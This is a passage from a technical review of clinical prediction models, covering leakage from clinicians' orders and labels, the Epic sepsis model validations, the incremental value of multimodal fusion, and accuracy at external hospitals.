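Of the 9,821 distinct combinations of those EHR values in the dataset, only 152 belonged to more than one patient, so a flexible model could identify a patient and repeat the label. To test this, the team built a lookup table that involved no learning and simply copied the label of an earlier X-ray with the same EHR values. It scored 0.717, nearly as much as the best model. The EHR models scored 0.930 for patients who had appeared in development but only 0.322 for new patients, slightly worse than the 0.335 that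 comes from calling every X-ray positive.

Splitting by patient removes this problem, but the labels for all of a patient's X-rays still came from one hospital admission, so a fracture could become the label of an X-ray taken years before the bone broke. Only 36% of X-rays had labels from their own admission, while 32% had labels from an earlier admission and 32% from a later one. The laboratory values and vital signs may also have been measured after the X-ray, because the program that extracted them set no time limit.

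The ranking of the sources changed once the team separated the patients and rebuilt the labels. The EHR variables did no better than predicting positive for every case, while images and the patient's earlier diagnoses both did better. One of the two networks that processed the images had been pretrained on 96.6% of them, without labels, so the team repeated the comparison with a network that had not been trained on any of them. Few developers check for this kind of overlap, which will matter more as models trained on public medical images become standard components.

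### Notes that reveal a plan

Free text can reveal the outcome even if it was written before the prediction is made. On the day of an operation, a surgeon may write that the patient should go home the next day. A model that predicts discharge from this note will often be right, but only because the note contains the surgeon's plan.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to remove such clues when predicting who would go home the day after spine surgery. They masked words such as "discharge" and "overnight", then used a language model to find other revealing terms and masked those too. It is unclear how much this reduced accuracy, because about 22% of the patients in the test set went home the next day, but the results after masking imply that only about 4% did.

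The study also shows that a leak can easily remain after a deliberate attempt to remove it. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team used only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, it allowed notes up to two days before discharge. The choice of notes therefore depended on the discharge date, and a note from the third day after surgery would show that the patient was still in hospital. A sound design would use notes from the same period for everyone.

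### How far clinicians' actions alone can predict

Earlier sections showed that the timing of a blood test can predict survival better than its result. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, went further and built models from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals without any test results, vital signs or notes. The inputs were basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus the first day's charges for items such as an ECG, two troponin tests for heart damage and an aspirin tablet.

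These models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full records of two hospitals. The AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for a stay of at least a week. These models were at a disadvantage because the charges did not include the time of day. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, the "first day" covered only half an hour, while the published model always had 24 hours of data.

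The two sets of models covered different patients, so the gaps are only approximate. The comparison also does not prove that models with full records rely on clinicians' orders, because very ill patients have both abnormal results and long lists of orders. It does show that a model can reach an AUROC near 0.89 for hospital deaths without any measurement of the patient's body. A developer who reports such a figure has therefore not yet shown that the model adds anything to what the doctors already think.

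A model that relies mainly on which tests doctors order can also misjudge an individual patient's risk. For example, a doctor may suspect a dangerous condition, order a test for it and rule it out when the result is normal. The model may still rate the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that the doctor might then order more tests to find out why.

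### The original Epic Sepsis Model

The best-studied example is a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, which makes one of the main American medical record systems. Epic released the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a form of logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give to patients they already suspect of having an infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

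Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan obtained a much lower figure, an AUROC of 0.63, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alarm threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alarms in 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. The sepsis cases it caught included 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

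Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ward doctors, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. The objection about tuning is reasonable, but the one about the threshold is weaker, because the AUROC covers all thresholds and the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed if the threshold had been higher. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but it amounts to one patient for every 38 stays with an alarm.

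*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared the sepsis prediction model with older scores in 60,507 admissions. At a threshold of 8, the model had better balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) but raised the alarm later than SIRS and SOFA.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then measured how accurate the model was before clinicians acted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria. The team calculated accuracy from the highest score in each stay, using three cut-off times.

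| Scores counted | AUROC | Correct alarms | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians placed their first order suggesting they suspected sepsis, the Epic model ranked patients no better than chance. Losing the clinicians' clues does not explain all of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less data of every kind. The median patient with sepsis had 79 orders on file when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the time of that first order. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, basic patient data and past visits, without any orders, and it fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Having less data could account for much of the Epic model's decline, but its larger drop suggests that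 it also depended on clinicians' actions.

The scoring method may also have lowered the figures. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. Patients without sepsis could therefore accumulate more scores, and a patient with hundreds of scores has more chances of a high one than a patient with twenty.

Epic responded, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that hospitals using the model had published good results, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Both sides could be right, because an alarm that comes after a doctor first suspects sepsis may still speed up treatment. Studies of patient care would need to test whether it does.

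### The updated model

Epic rebuilt the model as a set of decision trees that each hospital can tune to its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They calculated the AUROC twice, first from scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria and then from scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The third column of figures shows the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases.

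| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' orders | Correct alarms | Median warning before orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new model's AUROC hardly fell when the team excluded everything after clinicians' first orders, so the main criticism of the old model does not apply to it. It also performed better than the old model at every site. But the rise from 0.63 in 2021 to as much as 0.92 exaggerates the improvement, because the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on these same patients. The rest of the difference comes from other hospitals, another definition of sepsis and the inclusion of people seen only in the emergency department.

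The results also leave out some patients who most needed a warning. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the team excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

A model can have a high AUROC per patient even when most of its alarms are useless. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston while a new sepsis model ran silently. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians could not choose scores this way, because nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin.

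The team then tested, for each hour of the stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each correct one. Silencing alarms for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues found higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.86, for individual predictions over the next four hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model, unlike the Boston hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC differently, by averaging a separate value for each hour of the stay.

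### Labels that depend on clinicians

Part of the dispute over the original model was about how to define sepsis, which Epic had done using billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team accepted Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms but considered a definition based on billing codes alone too imprecise to be clinically useful. Billing codes also don't show when sepsis began, which an early-warning model has to predict.

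Clinical definitions can depend on clinicians' decisions. Wong, Currey and colleagues used Sepsis-3, which requires signs of failing organs and a suspected infection. In their data, an infection counted as suspected if clinicians had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody noticed therefore counted as free of sepsis.

If the model raises an alarm for such a patient, the test records a false alarm if the doctor dismisses it, but may count it as correct if the doctor believes it, takes a culture and starts antibiotics. The study cannot show how often the model finds cases that clinicians would have missed altogether, because the label does not include those cases. The alarms were also live during the study and could have influenced the orders, although the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites.

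Labels can be wrong for much simpler reasons. The labels in the chest X-ray benchmark that Bui and colleagues audited came from searching the titles of diagnosis codes for keywords. A model could predict these labels perfectly and still be useless for diagnosis, because many of the matches were wrong. The keyword "fracture" most often matched a code for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture. Only 11% of the patients labelled with tuberculosis had it, and many of the others had a history of the disease or a positive skin test. "Lung cancer" matched cancer of any organ, so only 14% of the patients with that label had a tumour that started in the lung.

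Some labels stand in for something that nobody recorded. Health systems that want to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest medical need may train a model to predict costs instead, because every bill is on file. But a patient who cannot get time off work or does not trust doctors may be very ill and cost little. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so a test against the recorded costs would not have found the problem.

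Treatment can distort a label too. If doctors give early antibiotics to the patients who worry them most, and most of these patients survive, a model may learn that such patients have a low risk of death. This prediction is correct as long as they continue to get antibiotics, but it becomes dangerous if someone uses it as a reason to withhold the drugs.

### Testing whether a model is ahead of the clinicians

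Yang and colleagues propose that developers first state the stage of care at which clinicians should use the model. Developers would then trace whether each important input comes from routine monitoring or from a clinician's suspicion of a problem. Vital signs can also reflect suspicion, because a worried nurse takes more of them, so deleting the orders from the data is not enough. If the model is meant for use before clinicians recognize a problem, developers would test it only on predictions from that period.

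Nobody can observe when a doctor first suspects a condition, so the test needs a recorded sign of suspicion, such as a note, an order or a treatment. The choice of sign can change the result considerably. For the original Epic model, Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.61 before the first order for fluids but 0.53 before the first blood culture. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several signs. They also caution against treating the difference between two cut-offs as the exact contribution of clinicians' judgement, because the patients and the amount of data also change with the cut-off.

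Some developers make the stronger claim that a model detects a patient's deterioration before the staff do. Yang and colleagues set out three tests of this claim. The first establishes when the deterioration became recognizable. Reviewers see the record only as it stood at a given time, without the outcome, later treatment or the model's score, and judge whether the patient was departing from the expected course. The second measures how well the model's scores agree with these judgements, including the number of false alarms. The third compares the time of the alarm with the time of the first sign that clinicians had noticed the deterioration.

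In a hypothetical case, a patient is recovering from pancreatic surgery. The reviewers see nothing wrong in the record as of 06:00 but recognize a problem in the record as of 12:00, and the surgeon orders a scan at 18:00. The problem became recognizable between 06:00 and 12:00, so the surgeon acted 6 to 12 hours later. An alarm at 14:00 would be good evidence that the model detected the problem four hours before the surgeon acted. An alarm at 05:00 would be a forecast, because the problem was not yet recognizable. An alarm at 10:00 could be either a detection or a forecast.

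Yang and colleagues argue for this proposal but have not applied it to any data. Expert reviewers are expensive and may disagree. A surgeon may also have been worried for hours before ordering the scan. Even so, the tests would answer a question the sepsis studies leave open, because the reviewers can identify deteriorating patients whom nobody treated.

### When clinicians' signals are useful

Clinicians' decisions are acceptable inputs if the model's purpose allows for them. A hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need tomorrow can use every order and planned discharge, because the forecast doesn't need to detect anything before clinicians do. A model that ranks patients by risk after doctors have begun investigating them can use the orders too. Yang and colleagues would restrict such a model to that stage of care. The model's most important inputs do not exist before anyone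 suspects a disease, and they may never appear in a hospital with few staff or tests.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest comparing what clinicians' actions imply with what the measurements show. Suppose a patient has a CT scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung. The doctors order nothing further, so a model of their actions predicts a low risk, but a separate model that reads the scan predicts a high one. Either the image model is wrong or the doctors have overlooked a clot, and either way somebody should look at the scan again.

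## How much an added source improves accuracy

An extra source can mean another scan, blood sample or bill, so a hospital needs to know how much the source improves predictions. Statisticians call this improvement the source's incremental value. Most studies report it as the difference in AUROC between the fused model and a model with less data. That difference depends heavily on the choice of comparison model.

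### The same image, two different gains

Suppose that a model that reads only a chest X-ray has an AUROC of 0.71. One hospital adds the X-ray to a weak model based on age and pulse, and another adds it to a strong model based on the full record. Assume that each source gives a score that follows one bell curve among ill patients and another, equally wide, among healthy ones. Assume also that the sources are independent within each group. If d is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, then

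AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

combined d² = (d of the existing model)² + (d of the X-ray)²

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The X-ray has a d of 0.78, so it adds 0.61 to d² at both hospitals.

| Existing model | d before | d after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Strong | 1.81 | 1.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

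The X-ray adds the same information both times, but the strong model already ranks 90% of pairs correctly, so it has fewer mistakes to correct. The gain of 0.10 also depends on the baseline, since the first hospital's fused model gains only 0.04 over the X-ray model alone.

### An audit of 177 studies

*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined how researchers make these comparisons. Feng started with the 97 studies in *Is Multimodal Better?*, a 2025 review by Benani and colleagues, and kept 81. Feng then searched PubMed for later work, randomly sampled 170 of the 926 records and kept 96 studies. The sample included records that a language model had rejected during screening, so that its mistakes would not bias the results. In each study, Feng compared the main fused model with the best model that used fewer sources, and never chose the fused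 model by its score.

The fused model performed better in about 89% of the studies. In the 127 studies that reported an AUROC for both models, the median gain was 0.042, and the middle half of the gains ranged from 0.020 to 0.100. The largest gain, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image model had an AUROC of 0.26, far worse than guessing.

Other reviews found similar success rates. Fusion did better in 69 of the 73 comparisons in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*. *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, which covers models that combine tissue images with molecular data, found one exception, MultiSurv, which predicted survival better from clinical data alone than from images and molecular data together (0.809 against 0.787 on the c-index, a measure similar to the AUROC but for survival times).

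Such one-sided results may partly reflect which studies get published. *Is Multimodal Better?* warns of this and rates 41% of its studies as having a high risk of bias. In Feng's data, gains were about 0.016 smaller for each tenfold increase in the number of test patients, as expected if small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. But this pattern was no longer statistically significant when Feng added studies from a second database, and the earlier review found no link between sample size and gain.

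The audit shows the same effect as the worked example. Fusion raised AUROC by a median of 0.127 when the comparison model's AUROC was 0.70 or lower, and by a median of 0.023 when it was above 0.90. However, fusion corrected a median of 32% of the wrongly ranked pairs in the first group and 38% in the second, so a small gain over a strong model can be a substantial improvement.

### The missing comparison

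A complete comparison for a model that combines a CT scan with laboratory values also tests a model that uses only the scan and one that uses only the laboratory values, on the same patients. The average gain was 0.046 in the 79 studies that made a complete comparison and 0.080 in the other 48. After adjustment for test-set size, external validation and period, the difference between the two groups was 0.030 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.056).

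The two groups of studies could differ in other ways, so Feng also tested the effect of missing comparisons within 78 of the complete studies. Leaving out the model for the strongest source would have raised their average gain from 0.046 to 0.108. This is a worst case, because researchers who skip a model will not always skip the best one. If each study had fitted a model to only one source, chosen at random, the gain would have risen by 0.035. That is almost the same as the gap between the two groups, so missing comparisons could plausibly explain the gap.

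In 33 of the 60 studies with a model based on routine clinical data, another source alone performed better. A hospital that already has the records and is considering an X-ray can still judge what the X-ray would add by comparing the combined model with the records-only model. Comparing the combined model with the X-ray-only model instead tests whether adding the records and fusing the two sources improves on the image alone.

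Complete comparisons have become less common, and other useful evidence is rare.

| What the study reported | 81 older studies | 96 recent studies (estimated share) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for every source | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Uncertainty of the gain | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Calibration of the fused model | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Net benefit or a similar analysis | 9.9% | 24.1% |
| Accuracy with a whole source absent | 3.7% | 7.2% |
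| Cost or burden of obtaining the source | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Prospective evaluation | 0% | 0% |
| Claim of clinical usefulness or better care | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The last row includes cautious statements that a model "may" help, so most researchers did not necessarily make bold claims. Studies with neither a net benefit analysis nor a prospective evaluation made the claims counted in that row almost as often. About 32% of researchers who had calculated net benefit stated outright that their model would improve care, compared with 7% of the others, although a calculation on old records cannot show that.

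### X-rays in intensive care

Lu and Nemati ran the kind of prospective evaluation that the audit did not find, testing their gated model in two San Diego intensive care units from October 2024 to May 2025. The model predicts whether a patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. They compared it with Vent.io, which uses only the records, and also asked physicians for predictions. They had used earlier patients to set each model's alarm threshold so that it would catch about 60% of those who needed a ventilator. The paper gives only rates for the models, so the counts in the table are worked out from those rates.

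| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ventilated cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vent.io (records only) | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.368 | 17 of 23 | 105 of 166 |
| Records and X-ray | 0.860 | 0.391 | 0.831 | 9 of 23 | 28 of 166 |
| The same, with another image network | 0.858 | 0.304 | 0.910 | 7 of 23 | 15 of 166 |
| Physicians | – | 0.214 | 0.961 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 233 |

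Adding X-rays raised the AUROC by 0.108 but roughly halved the number of ventilated cases caught. This can happen because the AUROC covers all thresholds, while sensitivity describes only one. The thresholds were meant to give 60% sensitivity, but the model without X-rays exceeded that and the model with X-rays fell short, so the table compares a model that raised many alarms with one that raised few. At equal sensitivity, the model with X-rays would probably cause fewer false alarms, but the paper does not report that comparison. Chance explains some of the shortfall, since catching 9 of 23 cases is compatible with a true sensitivity of 22% to 59%. The models' scores may also have shifted between the earlier patients and these, which a calibration plot could have revealed.

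The physicians made 247 predictions, and 14 of the patients went on a ventilator. The models' results imply about 189 cases, of which 23 ended in ventilation. Leaving out patients without an X-ray could explain the smaller total but not the additional ventilated cases. The paper defines right and wrong alarms in terms of predictions, so the same patient may have been counted more than once.

The same research group's earlier study of Vent.io, *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model* (Lam, Lu and colleagues, 2024), has a similar mismatch. It lists 16 ventilated patients, but its sensitivity of 0.632 fits 12 out of 19. A counting rule used in both studies therefore seems a more likely explanation than an error. Either way, the table is weak evidence that the models outperform physicians, because the two may not have been tested on the same cases. The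 physicians' result of 3 out of 14 is also compatible with a sensitivity as high as 48%.

The records-only model, Vent.io, did unusually badly in this comparison, with an AUROC of 0.752. When Lam and colleagues ran it silently at the same health system in January 2024, its AUROC was 0.908, and they planned to retrain it if that figure fell below 0.85. The low starting score left more room for X-rays to improve accuracy.

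However, Vent.io may not have deteriorated; patients who have X-rays may be harder to tell apart. In an internal test on such patients, a records-only model that Lu and Nemati trained on the same patients as the fused one scored only 0.757. An X-ray-only model scored 0.711 and the gated model 0.833, a gain of 0.076 over the better single source. Another fusion method gained only 0.019 from the same two sources, so the measured value of an X-ray also depends on how developers combine it with the records.

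### Which alarm a ward would prefer

In the table, Vent.io caught eight more ventilated cases than the first X-ray model but raised 77 more false alarms, or nearly ten for each extra case. That might be acceptable if a nurse only has to check on the patient after each alarm, but it would be too many if each alarm called a specialist team away from other work.

Checking every patient without any model would catch the remaining six cases but add 61 false alarms, again about ten per extra case. A ward that accepts this many false alarms could therefore check everyone, and a ward that doesn't would prefer the model with X-rays. At the thresholds tested, hardly any ward has a reason to choose Vent.io. With so few ventilated cases, two or three different results would change this conclusion.

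It might be better to lower the X-ray model's threshold until it catches the 60% that the developers intended. Lam and colleagues had chosen that target after clinicians asked for fewer false alarms. The hospital would need to set the threshold on new patients, because setting it on the test patients would make the result look too good.

### When the records already hold the answer

Mendes and colleagues tested what images and gene activity add to clinical data for predicting survival in 1,365 patients with lung cancer and 618 with kidney cancer. They then hid the tumour's stage, which describes its size and how far it has spread. The table gives the AUROCs.

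| Cancer | Clinical data | All sources | Clinical data, stage hidden | All sources, stage hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.716 | 0.760 | 0.582 | 0.712 |
| Kidney | 0.862 | 0.826 | 0.630 | 0.747 |

When the cancer stage was available, the other sources helped a little in lung cancer and made predictions slightly worse in kidney cancer. Only the lung difference was larger than the typical variation between rounds of cross-validation. When the stage was hidden, the same sources added 0.130 in lung cancer and 0.117 in kidney cancer. Doctors determine the stage partly from scans and tissue, so the images may largely replace information that the clinical data normally contain.

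In lung cancer, models that used only microscope images of the tissue reached 0.724 to 0.749, depending on how the team processed the images. Compared with these models, the gain from using all the sources shrinks from 0.044 to as little as 0.011. With the stage hidden, using all the sources was no better than using the tissue images alone in either cancer. This comparison is approximate, because the tissue results come from a separate experiment.

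The gain from adding sources can grow even when both models become less accurate. In another version of the lung cancer experiment, the team left missing values out of the calculation instead of filling them in. The AUROC fell to 0.652 for clinical data alone and 0.722 for all sources, but the gain rose from 0.044 to 0.070. Reporting only the gain would make the less accurate version look better.

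Hu and colleagues also found that combining sources helps mainly when no single source is much more predictive than the others. When they predicted whether lung tumours had many mutations, a model that used only gene activity was more accurate than the models that also used tissue images.

### What a fair comparison needs

Developers can avoid much of this confusion by fitting a model to each source as carefully as they fit the fused model, and testing all the models on the same patients. They already have the data, so the extra work is small. Reporting every AUROC next to the gain lets readers see how strong the comparison was.

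The gain also needs its own confidence interval. Researchers can bootstrap the test patients a few thousand times, record the difference between the two models' AUROCs each time, and take the middle 95% of those differences. Separate intervals for the two models are a poor substitute because they ignore that the same patients tend to be difficult for both.

The confidence interval matters because test sets are often small. The recent studies in Feng's audit had a median of 150 test patients. If 50 of them had the outcome, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.88. The interval for a difference between two AUROCs is usually narrower, but a gain of 0.04 could still easily be due to chance.

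Calibration plots for both models would show whether a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to the same observed risk in each. If it does not, the same threshold will trigger alarms at different observed risks, and developers should also report how many false alarms each model produces when both are set to the same sensitivity.

Missing sources are common. In Wang and Yang's data, 62.6% of admissions lacked at least one. To test how a fused model performs for patients without an X-ray, developers can remove the X-rays from the test data and compare the fused model with the records-only model on the same patients. If the fused model does worse, the hospital should use the records-only model for patients without an X-ray, and the reported gain applies only to patients who have one.

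The cost of adding a source depends on whether the hospital already collects the data. Using an X-ray that doctors have already taken costs almost nothing, while a genetic test may cost hundreds of dollars and take weeks. If adding such a test raised net benefit from 0.029 to 0.034 per patient, the gain of 0.005 would be equivalent to one more true positive for every 200 patients tested. At $300 a test, the hospital would pay $60,000 for each additional true positive.

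## Accuracy at other hospitals and in later years

A data source that improves predictions at one hospital may add little at another. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and treatment, and each hospital changes over the years. These differences and changes cause several forms of distribution shift.

### How hospitals differ

**Different patients.** A New York health system moved a delirium model from Mount Sinai Hospital to Mount Sinai Morningside, where the patients were older, with a median age of 75.8 instead of 72.6, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*. (Delirium is sudden confusion, common in older people in hospital.)

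How often an outcome occurs can differ between hospitals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion is not one-size-fits-all*, studied patients with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Within a year, 7% of patients from the institution that supplied the training data had died, compared with 19% of those from the institution used for external validation.

**Different devices or coding.** Doctors in Bern often list a stroke patient's other diseases together in a section on risk factors, not as separate diagnoses. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports that a language model trained on notes from Bern to find these diseases had an average F1 score of 0.92 on Bern's notes and 0.88 on notes from MIMIC-IV.

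*Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* tested a model developed on Boston data and found that it was less accurate on data from Amsterdam. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which many Dutch intensive care units give to prevent infection. A dose there is therefore weaker evidence that a doctor suspects an infection.

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 measurements across 216,536 intensive-care stays in two American databases, MIMIC-IV and the multi-hospital eICU, and the Swiss database HiRID. Between any two databases, 18 to 29 measurements showed statistically significant differences in their mean, spread, minimum and maximum. The number was highest (29) between the two American databases, but only seven measurements differed by a medium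 or large amount there, compared with 16 and 18 when the American databases were each compared with the Swiss one. In samples this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the size of a difference is more informative.

### When only the outcome frequency changes

If a model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at both institutions in the embolism study, the results for 1,000 patients at each would be as follows.

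| | 7% die | 19% die |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 56 | 152 |
| False alarms | 93 | 81 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 65% |
| Deaths among patients without an alarm | 1.6% | 5.0% |

Alarms are more often right at the second institution, but patients without an alarm are three times as likely to die.

A model's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, can rise even when the model gets worse at ranking patients by risk. The delirium model's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.91 at the second hospital, but its positive predictive value rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. This could be because delirium was more common there or because the alarm threshold worked differently.

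### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Suppose developers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 300 from the first and 20 from the second show pneumonia. The first hospital's X-rays have a small letter in the corner, and the model learns to predict pneumonia whenever the letter is present. Its AUROC is 0.76 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined, but 0.50 on those from either hospital alone.

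Early chest X-ray models had this problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found in 2018 that a network could almost always identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and that pneumonia was far more common in one system than in another. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on clues such as text markers on the image.

Combining sources does not necessarily help. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, give the example of a study that enrols older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger healthy people. Even in healthy people, memory scores fall and the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, shrinks with age. A model can therefore learn to recognize age from both sources, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation of the disease. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study of four intensive-care databases (Allyn and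 colleagues, 2026) in which models used site-specific features as shortcuts for predicting death.

### What external validation has found

Some models remain accurate at other hospitals. Duke University's Sepsis Watch combines fixed and changing patient data to predict sepsis. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency visits to Summa Health, a community health system, in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, a strong result for a period that included the pandemic. The AUPRC ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, which is hard to judge without each site's sepsis rate. As with the original Epic model, a high AUROC does not show how many alarms came before doctors suspected sepsis.

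The delirium model, which reads notes, also kept most of its accuracy without retraining. But its two hospitals belong to the same health system, so they may share staff training and record-keeping habits. Another delirium model, for older patients in intensive care, fell from an AUROC of about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an external database, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care*.

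A review of 28 studies covered models that predict hypothermia (a body temperature below 36°C) during surgery. The pooled c-index was 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation*. Differences between hospitals are a likelier cause of the drop than overfitting, which is Yesil's explanation. The models also scored 0.84 on their training patients, and overfitting to individual patients would have lowered the internal validation result too. Many of the models also used information from the operation itself, which would not be available for a prediction made before surgery.

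External tests are often too small to measure a drop in accuracy precisely. A breast cancer model by Chen and Huang (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, had a five-year AUROC of 0.822 in internal validation and 0.762 in 304 external patients. Its external c-index was 0.750, with a 95% interval from 0.654 to 0.843. Apelian (2026), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, reports an AUROC of 0.752 in 416 patients for a calculator that predicts death after gynaecological cancer surgery, with an interval from 0.570 to 0.935. The calculator's two versions had sensitivities of 57.1% and 42.9%, which would be consistent with identifying four and three of only seven deaths.

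### Whether fusion methods keep their advantage

Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of combining CT scans with health records. Concatenation joins the embeddings of the scan and the records. Contrastive learning first trains the model to give a patient's scan and records similar embeddings. With cross-attention, the model uses each source to select relevant information from the other, while with co-attention it uses one source to guide how it reads the other. The table gives AUROCs for death after an embolism and for major cardiac events such as heart attacks. For each task, it uses the more accurate of two ways of encoding the records.

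| Model | Embolism, internal | Embolism, external | Cardiac, internal | Cardiac, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT only | 0.837 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.725 |
| Records only | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.691 |
| Concatenation | 0.846 | 0.734 | 0.790 | 0.733 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.862 | 0.743 | 0.794 | 0.722 |
| Cross-attention | 0.846 | 0.723 | 0.796 | 0.731 |
| Co-attention, guided by CT | 0.842 | 0.712 | 0.791 | 0.740 |
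| Co-attention, guided by records | 0.824 | 0.724 | 0.791 | 0.736 |

For embolism, every model lost between 0.10 and 0.13, but the best fused model kept its lead over CT alone. For cardiac events, CT alone lost only 0.017, while the fused models lost 0.051 to 0.072. The largest gain from fusion therefore shrank from 0.054 to 0.015. Cross-attention had the best internal result but not the best external one.

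These rankings are uncertain. The external embolism data contained 435 scans and roughly 80 deaths. With a sample that size, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.81 around the best result, much wider than the study's own interval of 0.731 to 0.754. The external embolism data also came from Stanford, and the encoder used in that part of the table had been trained on Stanford records, so the test data were not entirely new to the encoder.

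### Weak sites behind a good average

In the pneumonia example, the pooled AUROC was 0.76 although the model was useless at both hospitals. Pooling raised the AUROC because the model ranked patients at one hospital above patients at the other, a comparison that no doctor needs. Calculating the AUROC within each hospital excludes these comparisons.

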